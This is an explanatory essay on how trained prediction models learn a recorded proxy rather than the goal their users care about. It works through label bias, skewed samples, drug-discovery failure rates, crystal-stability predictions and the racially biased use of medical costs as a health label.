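# When a model is trained to predict a stand-in for the real goal

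## What a trained model learns to predict

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a developer fits a program, called a model, to recorded examples so that it can predict the answer for new cases. Banks use such models to estimate who will default on a loan, hospitals to estimate who will fall ill, and chemists to estimate how a molecule will behave. The records contain whatever somebody measured and stored, such as a bill, a diagnosis, an arrest or a rater's mark. Often the people who use the model care about something else, which nobody measured or could measure cheaply, so they use the recorded quantity as a stand-in. How much this matters depends on how much the two differ and on what people do with the predictions.

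The stand-in can go unnoticed for a long time. In *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, Wentworth (2022) recalls working as a data scientist at a startup that wanted more visitors to complete its sign-up pages. The team ran A/B tests, which show two versions of a page to different visitors and compare how many click through, and some changes moved the rate by 10% or so. Wentworth then found in the server logs that pages took seconds to load during traffic spikes, several times a day, and that a delay of only 300 milliseconds cut click-through by 30%. (He says in a footnote that he made up the numbers, but that the story is true and delay had a far larger effect than anything else the team had seen.) Some of the biggest gains had come from reordering screens, because an extra screen before the slow one hid the delay. The team had taken those gains as evidence of which content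 visitors cared about. It had counted the clicks correctly, but the differences mostly reflected server delay.

Wentworth also claims that most experiments turn out this way, and that people who specify a prediction precisely usually end up predicting something other than what they meant. He bases how often this happens on his own experience, not a count. We can be more certain about trained models, because we can work out mathematically exactly which quantity their predictions approach.

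### Labels, losses and averages

A training example has an input and a label, which is the recorded value the model has to reproduce for that example. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a survey of methods for incompletely labelled records, includes a toy table for diabetes. One row describes a 63-year-old patient with fatigue, ten trips to the toilet a day, no blurred vision and no family history of the disease. Its label is 1, for diabetes. The target is the quantity that the labels together define, which here is the chance that a patient with these attributes is labelled 1.

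Training also needs a measure of failure. A loss function assigns each prediction a penalty that depends on how it compares with the label, and training adjusts the model to make the average penalty as low as possible. Take squared error, and ten patients with identical inputs, two of whom have label 1 and eight label 0. The model has nothing to tell them apart by, so all ten get the same number p. For any set of labels y with average m,

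average of (y − p)² = average of (y − m)² + (m − p)².

The first term on the right is the variance of the labels, here 0.16, which does not depend on p. The second term is zero only when p equals m. The average squared error is 0.20 for a prediction of 0, 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5, and 0.16 for a prediction of 0.2, the average label, so training with squared error moves the model's predictions toward the average label for each input.

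Log loss is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0, where p is the predicted probability of a 1. If a share q of the patients have label 1, the average loss is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is lowest when p = q, the actual probability of a 1. The same calculation works for labels with many possible values, such as the next word of a text, which developers first train a language model to predict.

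*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) reviews the general theory of penalties for forecasts. A penalty is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the forecast equals the true distribution of outcomes. Log loss is strictly proper, and so is squared error on yes-or-no outcomes, known in meteorology as the Brier score. Brier proposed it in 1950 as a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. The review includes a theorem about predicting labels from inputs. Minimizing a strictly proper penalty over a whole population yields the true distribution of labels for each input, and only strictly proper penalties guarantee this. The theorem holds for any column of data that a developer uses as the label, whether or not that column was the right one.

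The averages are also specific to the population they came from. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) opens with the life table that the astronomer Edmond Halley built in 1693 from birth and death records of the city of Breslau. The table shows 445 people alive at age 40 and 436 at age 41, so the chance of dying within the year was 9 in 445, about 2%. Halley used such odds to price life annuities, which pay a yearly sum until the buyer dies. Death was a good label for this purpose because it is exactly what ends the payments. But the odds came from Breslau, so an English seller who relied on them was assuming that his customers died at the same rate.

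### What more data can fix

Training sets are finite, so a model's prediction differs from the population average by chance. Statisticians call this difference estimation error. If 10% of similar patients have label 1, a sample of 100 gives a typical error of 3 percentage points, a sample of 10,000 gives 0.3 and a million gives 0.03. More data reduces this error but doesn't change what the model is trained to predict. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to treat every input separately, the error disappears and the prediction is exactly the average label.

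Some errors in the labels cancel out in training. If a blood-pressure cuff's errors average out to zero for every kind of patient, the model learns the true average pressure. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) points out that analysts often assume all label errors are of this harmless kind. When the errors lean in one direction for some inputs, good performance on the recorded label does not guarantee good performance on the true one.

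Sample size is no cure for a skewed sample either. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared surveys of COVID-19 vaccination with the official count of first doses. A survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021, while a panel of about 1,000 people, which its organizers had recruited by post, was off by 4.2. They write the error of a survey average as a product:

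error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the population, n the number of respondents, σ the spread of the answers, and ρ the correlation between being vaccinated and answering the survey. With roughly 250 million US adults, half of them vaccinated, 250,000 responses and a correlation of 0.01 give an error of about 16 points. The usual margin of error leaves out ρ and shrinks towards zero as the number of responses grows. By their calculation, the big survey's estimate of national uptake in April 2021 was no better than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

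When labels are biased, collecting more data can make a model appear fairer while making it less fair by the intended label. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) trained models on census records labeled by whether a person earns over $50,000, and supposed that the user wanted to know what people's skills deserved. They simulated that intended label by changing enough women's labels from 0 to 1 to match the men's rate. As a method designed to even out the model's accuracy between the sexes collected more examples, the accuracy gap narrowed on the recorded labels but widened on the intended ones. An experiment with offensive-language labels on tweets had a similar result. Both experiments were set up in ways that favor this result, since the intended label in the first was invented and the second deliberately used the most biased annotator for each tweet.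 They therefore show that the problem can occur, but not how often it does.

### Two groups with the same risk

Suppose an illness affects 10% of the people in each of two groups every year, and each group has 100,000 members. Doctors record 80% of the cases in the first group but only 40% in the second, whose members see doctors less often. They never record a false case. The files then contain 8,000 cases for the first group and 4,000 for the second, and a perfect model with unlimited data and the group among its inputs outputs 8% and 4%. Testing the model against the files will reveal no error, because exactly 4% of the people with a score of 4% have a recorded case. A clinic that invites everyone with a score above 5% for a check-up will invite the whole first group and nobody from the second.

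Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, derive the general formula that a group's recorded risk equals its true risk times its recording rate. The formula assumes that there are no false records and that every true case within a group is equally likely to be recorded. The files contain only the product. A recorded risk of 4% may come from a 10% risk with 40% of cases recorded, a 4% risk with every case recorded, or a 16% risk with a quarter of cases recorded. Doctors are thought to diagnose roughly a quarter of intimate partner violence cases. Without outside information, nobody can tell a rare condition from an under-recorded one, however many rows the file has.

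Outside information changes that. Bekker and Davis show that anyone who knows the recording rates can divide by them to get the true risk. In the example, 8% over 0.8 and 4% over 0.4 both come to 10%. If the records also contain false cases, the true risk is (recorded risk − f)/(r − f), where r is the share of true cases recorded and f the share of healthy people wrongly recorded. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which deals with a language model that labels rule-breaking posts, confirms that this correction is exact when both rates are known. It also warns that rates taken from a convenient test set may be wrong for the posts that matter most. Shanmugam and Pierson need less outside information. If the same symptoms mean the same risk in both groups, they can recover the ratio of the two groups' risks without knowing either risk. In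 the example, the ratio would show that the groups have equal risk, but not that the risk is 10%.

For these two groups, a model that fits the label better can fit the truth worse. Suppose the developer removes group membership from the inputs and the model can't infer it from the inputs that remain. The model now outputs 6% for everyone. It matches the files less well than before, but its average squared distance from the true 10% falls from 20 to 16 (in squared percentage points), and the clinic treats both groups alike. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* works out when leaving out an input is sure to help in this way, with rearrest as the label and reoffending as the outcome of interest. When the labels are sounder, it is better to keep the input. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used a diabetes label that drew on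 a blood test of everyone surveyed, and a model without race and ethnicity underestimated the risk of Asian, Black and Hispanic patients. A developer deciding whether to leave out an input therefore needs to know how the labels were produced, because the model's fit to them can't settle the question.

### Proxies, goals and three questions

The end goal is the outcome that a model's users care about, and a proxy is a measurable quantity that they use in its place. In the example, the end goal is to find the people who are ill, and the proxy is the recorded diagnosis. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, write Y for the recorded proxy and Y* for the outcome that decision-makers have in mind. Y* is the end goal, which they call the "target variable of interest", but a model learns to predict Y.

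Some proxies are also intermediate steps toward the end goal. Knowing a protein's shape, for example, may bring a chemist closer to a drug, but the chemist still has to find a molecule that binds to the protein, and that molecule still has to help patients. Even a perfect measurement of such a proxy can leave most of the work undone. A recorded diagnosis, by contrast, is a result of the illness, and recording more diagnoses doesn't make anyone ill or well.

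Anyone who builds or judges a model of this sort has to answer three questions. The first is whether the label matches the end goal, which it did not in the two groups. The second is whether the data represent the cases of interest. The survey of Facebook users did not, and a lender's files may not either, because they show repayment only for people who got a loan. The third is whether acting on the proxy moves the end goal. Guerdan and colleagues describe a treatment program that can raise patients' medical costs while improving their health, so a model of costs could make a helpful program look harmful. Their paper lists five sources of mismatch between proxy and goal, including measurement error, outcomes that go unseen because of earlier decisions, and the effects of the decisions themselves. These sources can occur together, and a good answer to one question does not settle the other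 two. At Wentworth's startup, the clicks were a fair label and the data came from the right visitors, but the team was wrong about why a change had worked.

### Reading, choosing and optimizing

How good a proxy has to be depends on its use. The lightest use is to read a prediction as a forecast of the label. An insurer that wants to know how many diagnoses to expect next year can take the 8% and the 4% as they stand, and needs only to know what the doctors record. (Someone who reads the 4% as the second group's true risk has slipped from the label to the end goal, and needs the correction for missed cases.)

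Choosing by a prediction requires more, because the proxy must rank the available cases as the end goal would, though its level can be wrong. If doctors missed the same share of cases everywhere, every score would shrink by the same factor and the order would stay the same. Bekker and Davis describe an unequal pattern that also preserves the order, in which the clearest cases are the most likely to be recorded. The order is wrong across the two groups, because a member of the first with a true risk of 6% scores 4.8% and ranks above a member of the second with a true risk of 10%, who scores 4%. A similar issue arose in a debate over the vaccine surveys. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, agrees that big surveys are no panacea but objects that no single number can sum up a survey's fitness for every purpose, such as following trends. The figures that Bradley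 and colleagues report for the Facebook survey partly support this objection. The survey's ranking of the states barely agreed with the official one in March 2021 (a rank correlation of 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement) and agreed fairly well in May (0.78), although its national level was further off by then.

Optimizing against a prediction means changing the options, or generating new ones, until the score is as high as possible. The ranking by score then has to hold for cases unlike any in the data, and the search favors cases whose score is too high. Past some point, the score may keep rising while the end goal gets worse, which researchers call overoptimization. If the startup had let a program rearrange its pages to maximize clicks alone, the program might well have added more screens before the slow one without changing the server.

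## The steps between a prediction and its goal, and what a weak one costs

When a proxy is an intermediate step toward the end goal, it helps to write down all the other steps, working back from the end goal to the model's output. It also helps to note what a candidate has to do to pass each step, how anyone would find out whether it had, and how many of the candidates that reach the step fail. Drug discovery is a good case to practise on, because researchers have been counting its failures since the 1960s and one of its early steps can now be predicted very accurately.

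### From a protein's shape to a patient's health

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. Its developers trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that laboratories have worked out by experiment. Each label is a set of measured atom positions, so the model learns to predict the folded shape as experimenters would record it. Deep Phenotype's *Sources & Evidence*, the companion to an essay by the computer scientist Daphne Koller, explains that these data were so useful because evolution changes a protein's shape much more slowly than its sequence. Proteins that share only 20–25% of their amino acids routinely fold the same way, so a model can learn from the proteins of bacteria, yeast and humans together. The public database of AlphaFold's predictions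 now holds more than 214 million structures.

A drug developer's end goal is a treatment that makes patients better. Almost all drugs work by changing what some protein does, as *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* explains, and developers then have to show that the molecule is specific, reaches its protein, is acceptably safe and works in people. Written out from the shape onwards, the steps are roughly these:

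| Step | What has to be true | How developers find out |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | The predicted shape matches the real one | X-ray crystallography, electron microscopy |
| Binding | A molecule attaches firmly to this protein and to few others | Test-tube assays |
| Activity in cells | The molecule changes what the protein does in a living cell | Cell cultures |
| Exposure in tissue | Enough of it reaches the diseased tissue | Blood levels and animal tissue, rarely human tissue |
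| Safety | A dose that works does no unacceptable harm | Animal studies, then human trials |
| Benefit | Patients feel better or live longer | Clinical trials, often lasting years |

The protein must also play a part in causing the disease, a requirement that comes before all of these. If it doesn't, a molecule can pass the first five steps and still do nothing for the patient. (Drug developers call this protein the drug's target, which differs from the machine learning sense of the word.)

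AlphaFold's prediction covers the first row. An accurate shape helps chemists look for molecules that fit, and AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, partly covers the second row by predicting how a protein and a small molecule fit together. But it still outputs atom positions, not how strongly the molecule binds or what effect that has in a cell. Deep Phenotype also warns that what holds for folding may not hold for function, because a protein's interactions and its role in the body can differ between species even when the fold is the same.

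Drugs that bind equally well can differ widely at the exposure step. *Structure–Tissue Exposure/Selectivity Relationship (STR) on Carbamates of Cannabidiol* defines a drug's selectivity for a tissue as its concentration there divided by the sum of its concentrations in all tissues. Suppose two drugs for a brain disease bind equally well, so a model trained on binding data would score them the same. The first reaches 6 units in the brain and a total of 4 in the other organs, a selectivity of 0.6. The second reaches 1 unit in the brain and 9 elsewhere, a selectivity of 0.1. If concentrations rise in proportion to the dose, getting 6 units of the second drug into the brain takes six times the dose and puts 54 units into the other organs.

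A molecule that binds to a protein is called a ligand, and most ligands never become drugs. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (Bender et al., 2026), a perspective article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, points out that a search for ligands considers only some of the properties a drug needs. One of its co-authors says in *AI in Drug R&D* (Shaywitz, 2026) that public databases contain more than a million known bioactive ligands, while the number of marketed drugs is in the thousands. Ligands were therefore already plentiful before AI made them easier to find. The ratio isn't a failure rate, though, because nobody tried to turn most of those ligands into medicines.

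### Where drug candidates fail

Phase I clinical trials mainly test safety in a small number of people, Phase II trials look for the first evidence of benefit in patients, and Phase III trials test for benefit on a larger scale. Koller's companion piece collects the data on where and why drug candidates drop out. She runs a drug company, insitro, and her view that the industry understands too little about disease also favors the kind of work her company does, but the piece cites published papers for its figures.

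Hwang and colleagues (2016) followed 640 new drugs that entered late-stage trials between 1998 and 2008. Deep Phenotype reports that 54% of them failed. Of the drugs that failed, 57% did not work well enough, 17% were unsafe and 22% were dropped for commercial or funding reasons. Arrowsmith (2011) found that lack of efficacy explained 51% of failures in Phase II and 66% in Phase III. According to Kola and Landis (2004), poor absorption and similar problems fell from about 40% of failures in 1991 to about 10% in 2000, after companies began to test for them early and in bulk. So developers have fixed a weak step before, once they had a quick test for it.

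It is harder to say what went wrong when a drug "lacks efficacy". The drug may have acted on a protein that doesn't drive the disease, too little of it may have reached the tissue, or the trial may have been too small or enrolled the wrong patients. None of the papers Koller's piece cites splits the failures among these causes. Her strongest company example is AstraZeneca, which imposed stricter checks on the choice of protein, drug exposure and the choice of patients. Its success rate from choosing a candidate to completing Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. Based on its own reading of its projects, not a statistical result, the company concluded that the main remaining cause of failure was a wrong hypothesis about the disease.

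Genetics offers a more direct test. Some people carry natural variants of a gene that make a disease more or less likely, which is evidence that the gene's protein helps cause it. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drug programs with such evidence were 2.6 times as likely to go from Phase I to the market as programs without it. In most disease areas the advantage was largest in Phases II and III and smallest in Phase I. We would expect this pattern if the choice of protein matters, because genetic evidence bears on whether the protein causes the disease but bears little on whether a particular molecule is well made. The comparison is observational, so programs with genetic support may differ in other ways too. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*,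 adjusted for some of those differences and still found the advantage in Phases II and III. For diseases that a single gene causes, the advantage also held for programs whose results came in after the genetic finding. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* finds that trials that stopped early had less genetic support than others (an odds ratio of 0.73). Still, only about 10% of clinical programs end in approval, so even a 2.6-fold improvement from choosing better proteins would leave roughly three in four failing.

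*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader count, pooling 32 publications on trials since 1963. It puts the failure rate from Phase I to approval at about 91% in the 2010s, close to its level in the 1960s, and attributes 77% of failures to biological causes. Several of its authors belong to groups that promote alternatives to animal testing, and the paper presents these figures as evidence that animal studies predict poorly. However, its "biological" category combines efficacy, safety and the drug's passage through the body, so the 77% figure can't show which step caused the failures. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) replies to a letter whose title makes a similar objection, that persistent failure does not establish animal models as a root cause.

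Early results for drugs that AI helped discover fit the same pattern. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, reports that molecules from companies built around AI succeeded in Phase I 80–90% of the time, well above the historical average, but in Phase II only about 40% of the time, which is normal. The sample included only about sixty molecules and was not random. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection from Bender and colleagues that most of these programs worked on well-established biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The Phase I result may therefore partly reflect cautious choices as well as better molecules.

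To see what such improvements are worth, suppose that 60% of candidates pass Phase I, 30% pass Phase II and 60% pass Phase III, so 10.8% pass all three. Raising the Phase I or Phase III pass rate by ten percentage points increases this to 12.6%, while raising the Phase II rate by ten points increases it to 14.4%. Bender and colleagues built a fuller model that included costs and durations, and Shaywitz reports that equal improvements helped most when they raised clinical success, especially around Phase II. In the made-up example, raising the Phase I rate from 60% to 85% would increase the overall rate to 15.3% if the additional candidates did as well in Phase II as the others. If they were safe but ineffective, they would fail in Phase II instead of Phase I, at greater expense.

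Early savings still have value. Szalay, writing for the OECD, estimates that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step, for example from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. But Szalay finds that in the earliest phases, running fewer experiments saves more than failing less often.

### Small differences between energies

In materials science, a model can predict a crystal's formation energy well and still misjudge whether the crystal is stable, even though the step from one to the other looks small. Chemists looking for new solids, for batteries or solar cells for instance, often first ask whether a proposed crystal would be stable. Many models predict its formation energy, which is the energy change when the crystal forms from its pure elements. Researchers usually state it in electronvolts (eV) per atom, and a negative value means that forming the crystal releases energy.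 Most of the labels come from slow quantum-mechanical calculations, so a fast model that reproduces them saves a lot of computing.

A compound with a negative formation energy can still be unstable, because the same atoms might release more energy by forming something else. Suppose a compound AB has a formation energy of −1.00 eV per atom, and the best alternative, an equal mixture of A₂B and AB₂, averages −0.97 eV per atom. AB is stable, but only by 0.03 eV per atom. For each overall composition, researchers find the lowest energy that any mixture of known compounds can reach, and they call the resulting boundary the convex hull. A compound's stability depends on its distance from this boundary, which can be far smaller than its formation energy.

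In this example, the model's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.06 eV per atom. That is 6% of AB's formation energy, which looks excellent on a chart of predicted against true values. If the alternative's energy is known exactly, the model will classify AB as unstable whenever its error exceeds +0.03 eV per atom, or half a standard deviation, which happens 31% of the time. If the model also has to predict the alternative's energy, errors that affect both compounds equally cancel in the difference between the two energies, while independent errors increase the error in that difference.

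Predicting that an unstable crystal is stable can do even more damage in a search, because most proposed crystals are unstable. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidates are stable by 0.03 eV per atom and the other 9,900 are unstable by 0.10. A model with an error of 0.06 will correctly pick about 69 of the stable crystals, but it will also pick about 470 unstable ones, so only 13% of its picks will be stable. If the error falls to 0.02, the model will pick about 93 stable crystals and almost certainly no unstable ones.

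*A critical examination of compound stability predictions from machine-learned formation energies* (Bartel, Trewartha and colleagues, 2020) tested seven models on about 85,000 compositions. The models predicted formation energies well, but those that used only a compound's chemical formula were poor at picking out stable compounds. A model that also received the arrangement of the atoms did much better, though nobody knows that arrangement in advance for a truly new compound.

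By 2025, better models and more calculations had largely closed the gap at this step, which had looked serious five years earlier. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark that scores models on their energy errors and on whether they correctly classify crystals as stable or unstable. The paper reports that a model with small average errors can still produce many false positives if its predictions fall close to the stability boundary. The best entries had passed 0.9 on F1 by 2025. F1 combines the share of picks that are stable with the share of stable crystals found, and equals 1 when both are perfect.

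Even a model with a perfect score on the benchmark would predict only calculated stability, usually for a crystal at absolute zero. A chemist would still have to find ingredients, temperatures and a reaction that produce the crystal and not something else. There may be no practical way to make a stable crystal. An unstable one may also last for ages once made, as diamond does, though it is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure. After synthesis, the material still has to conduct, absorb light or do whatever else its makers wanted.

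### When an intermediate step is enough

A prediction of an intermediate step can stand in for the end goal if three conditions hold. Nothing else about the candidate can affect the later steps, someone must know how the later outcome follows from the prediction, and the prediction's errors must be small compared with the margins that decide the outcome. Calculated crystal stability meets the first two conditions, because it depends only on the energies of the compound and its competitors, and a researcher who knows those can work it out with simple arithmetic. Whether it meets the third depends on the model, as the difference between an error of 0.06 and one of 0.02 showed. For synthesis, even the first two conditions fail, because the outcome also depends on how fast competing reactions run, which nobody can calculate reliably for most new compounds.

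Binding strength fails the first condition for drugs. Two molecules that bind the same protein equally well can differ in how they dissolve, how fast the liver breaks them down and which other proteins they affect, and binding strength provides little information about these properties. Even if a developer knew all of them, the step from a changed protein to a healthier patient would fail the second condition for most untreated diseases.

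Other users may need little more than the same AlphaFold prediction. A laboratory that has taken X-ray measurements of a protein needs a rough shape to begin interpreting them, and it can use a predicted one. The remaining steps are standard, and a badly wrong shape will not fit the measurements.

### How much a weak step costs

In practice developers often have to use a proxy that fails these conditions, because they have nothing better. What they can do is work out how much they lose by it. Give every candidate a proxy score P and a true value G, both scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If P and G are jointly normal with correlation r, the true value is

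G = r × P + √(1 − r²) × E,

where E is a random part with average 0 that has nothing to do with P. A developer who tests N candidates and takes the one with the highest score learns nothing about E by doing so, and E averages out to zero. The expected true value of the chosen candidate is therefore

r × m(N),

where m(N) is the expected highest value among N random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws m is 2.51, and for 10,000 it is 3.85.

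With r = 0.5 and 10,000 candidates, the chosen one is on average 1.93 standard deviations better than a random one. With r = 0.8 and only 100 candidates, it is 2.01 standard deviations better. The weaker proxy would need nearly 20,000 candidates to match that, because m grows by only about half when the number of candidates rises a hundredfold, while the gain is proportional to r.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, used a related model to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug roughly doubled every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even though making and testing molecules became far cheaper. They define a test's predictive validity as how well it ranks candidates in the order that a later, more definitive measure would, expressed as a correlation. They then calculate what share of the candidates that pass the test would succeed. Over much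 of the range they studied, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved this share more than testing ten times as many candidates did. When the correlation was very low, even several orders of magnitude more testing hardly helped.

The formula for G gives a similar result. Suppose a candidate has to be in the true top 1% to succeed. When r is 0.5, the best-scoring of 10,000 candidates has about a 32% chance of this. Testing 100,000 candidates raises the chance to about 44%, while keeping the original 10,000 and increasing r to 0.6 raises it to about 49%. If instead only one candidate in 100,000 is good enough, the two improvements help about equally, each raising the chance from roughly 0.4% to a little under 1%. Scannell and Bosley likewise find that throughput matters most when successes are very rare and the test is already good.

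They suggest that the industry's costs rose because good laboratory models of a disease lead to cures, after which researchers stop using those models and turn to diseases whose models are worse. They call this a hypothesis, and their calculations show only that a small fall in validity could have cancelled the gains in speed. Nobody has measured the fall. They point out that measuring validity precisely would mean testing many candidates both in the laboratory and in people, and most of those candidates would be failures that nobody would give to patients.

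Despite the arithmetic above, scoring many candidates with an imperfect model can still help a lot when the step is a good one to improve. *DrugGym*, a simulation of drug discovery programs, compared programs that made 200 molecules each. Without a scoring model, 7% of the programs succeeded, and with a noisy model that scored 20 molecules for every one tested, 73% did. Success meant that a simulated program reached its goal, not that a drug helped patients. Scoring extra molecules takes little compute, and if the score correlates reasonably well with what the next experiment measures, using it is much better than picking at random.

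### Chains of steps

Most paths have several steps, and their weaknesses compound. Suppose the prediction correlates at 0.8 with binding, binding at 0.8 with activity in cells, activity at 0.8 with the effect in animals, and that effect at 0.8 with benefit to patients. If every relation is linear and each step affects later ones only through the next, the correlations multiply:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41.

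Each link looks strong on its own, but choosing the best of 10,000 candidates by the first score gives an expected true value of 1.58, which is less than choosing the best of 100 would give with a single link of 0.8.

Koller and Bender and colleagues see drug discovery as more like a chain with one weak link. If three links have correlations of 0.95 and the fourth has 0.3, their product is 0.26. Making the three strong links perfect raises the product only to 0.30, while raising just the weak one to 0.4 gives 0.34. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real correlations, but they show how great progress in predicting a protein's shape could leave the success rate of clinical trials much the same.

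The multiplication is only an approximation for real projects. A measurement can relate to the end goal by a second route that skips the steps in between, which would make the true correlation higher than the product. Developers also test again at each step instead of relying on the first score alone. Scannell and Bosley simulated this repeated filtering. Each test passed the top tenth of candidates, and they also defined success as being in the top tenth. One test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for each true success. Two tests at 0.7 needed 33 and three at 0.6 needed 70, and a smaller share of their final picks were right.

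An additional test helps only if it adds information about the goal. Two tests that measure different things, such as efficacy and toxicity, do much better together than either does alone, although fewer candidates will pass both. But Scannell and Bosley also find that a second test can make the final choices worse if it agrees closely with the first but has little relation to the outcome. A laboratory that validates a new assay by showing that it matches the old one may therefore not have improved its choices, and may have made them worse. It can find out only by comparing the assay with a later step on the path to the goal.

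### When scores do not follow a bell curve

All of this assumes that scores and true values are jointly normal. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions and report that the results were sometimes identical, often similar, and sometimes different in predictable ways. The assumption matters most in the extreme tail of the scores, where a search for the best candidate ends up.

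A test might work as before, with a correlation of 0.8, except that one candidate in a thousand interferes with the equipment. Each of these artifacts gets a score of 6, higher than any normal candidate is likely to reach, but its true value is no better than average. The overall correlation falls only to 0.79. With 100 candidates, there is a 10% chance that one is an artifact, so the expected true value of the top pick drops from 2.01 to about 1.8. With 10,000 candidates, about ten will be artifacts, one of them will almost certainly come out on top, and the expected true value falls to practically zero. In this case, testing more candidates makes the choice worse, and a correlation measured on a typical sample would not reveal the problem.

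The tails can also help if a few candidates are much better than a bell curve would allow and the test's errors stay modest. The exceptional candidates then stand out, and a larger search finds more of them. A developer can check which situation applies by measuring the twenty or fifty highest scorers with a slower and better test. If their results are much worse than r × P predicts, more searching with the same score will mostly find more errors. Molecules unlike those in the training data are a common source of such errors.

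### Where the effort goes

Shaywitz finds that much of the AI work in drug discovery goes into finding ligands rather than into the weak steps that do so much damage, because that problem has plentiful labels and suits the methods. Deep Phenotype makes the same point about exposure in human tissue. Few models of exposure exist because laboratories rarely measure it and the true answer arrives late and is expensive to obtain, although it may explain a good part of the failures. Greka (2026), in *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology*, also regards the choice of protein as the main constraint on drug development, though she too is recommending her own research program.

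Developers show similar crowding in their choice of proteins. Deep Phenotype cites an analysis by the consultancy L.E.K., which found that 37 proteins accounted for about a quarter of the roughly 13,600 drug-protein pairings in the 2024 pipeline. The number of new proteins entering the pipeline fell from around 100 a year before the pandemic to 30 in 2024, while the pipeline nearly doubled between 2015 and 2024. Commercial caution could explain this even if AI played no part. Developers also make little use of the genetic evidence that predicts success. Among proteins that drugs had already targeted in trials and that had genetic support for at least one disease, Minikel and colleagues found that companies had pursued unsupported diseases over supported ones by 17 to 1. This is partly because much of the evidence is recent, and programs that start from a genetic finding have taken 13 years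 on average to reach a first trial.

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same tendency across the natural sciences. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations, but AI research covered a range of topics about 5% narrower and was concentrated in areas with a lot of data. Scientists chose whether to use AI, so some of the difference may reflect which fields and scientists took it up first. The study also measures the spread of topics but not their importance, so its figures would look the same if a field had narrowed onto the right problem.

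Scientists who work where the data are may individually be making a sensible choice. Experiments there are quick, progress is easy to show, and managers can count molecules tested far more easily than they can estimate a correlation with an outcome ten years away. Scannell, in Shaywitz's account, adds that a company can patent a molecule it invents and keep most of the profit, but a company that works out which laboratory test predicts benefit to patients may help its competitors as much as itself. Shaywitz therefore suggests that disease foundations, public funders and groups of companies may have to pay for that work together.

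## Choosing the label to train on

Developers often can't do much about the weak steps between a prediction and its goal, but they can usually choose, to some extent, what the model predicts. An insurer may have records of costs, diagnoses and hospital stays for the same patients, and any of these could be the label for a model used to find people who need care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) call this choice perhaps the most important decision in developing a prediction algorithm. They had unusually good evidence for this because they could try several labels on the same patients.

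### Medical costs as a label for illness

Many American health systems run care management programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help decide who gets one. By industry estimates, these algorithms score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of them at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrollment. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the program would help them.

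The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, which included diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict its label, each patient's total medical costs in the next year. Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. In the top 5% of scores, the average was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the same score, Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had higher blood pressure and worse laboratory results for diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, so differences in how doctors recorded diagnoses don't fully explain the gap.

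Both results can be true because the health system spent, on average, $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely causes, such as transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and doctors' own bias. Average costs did not reveal the gap, because Black patients cost 12% more than white patients overall, but they had 58% more active conditions.

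To estimate the effect on the program, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the 97th percentile for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses from the same year the algorithm was predicting, so it measures the gap but doesn't show what a better model would achieve.

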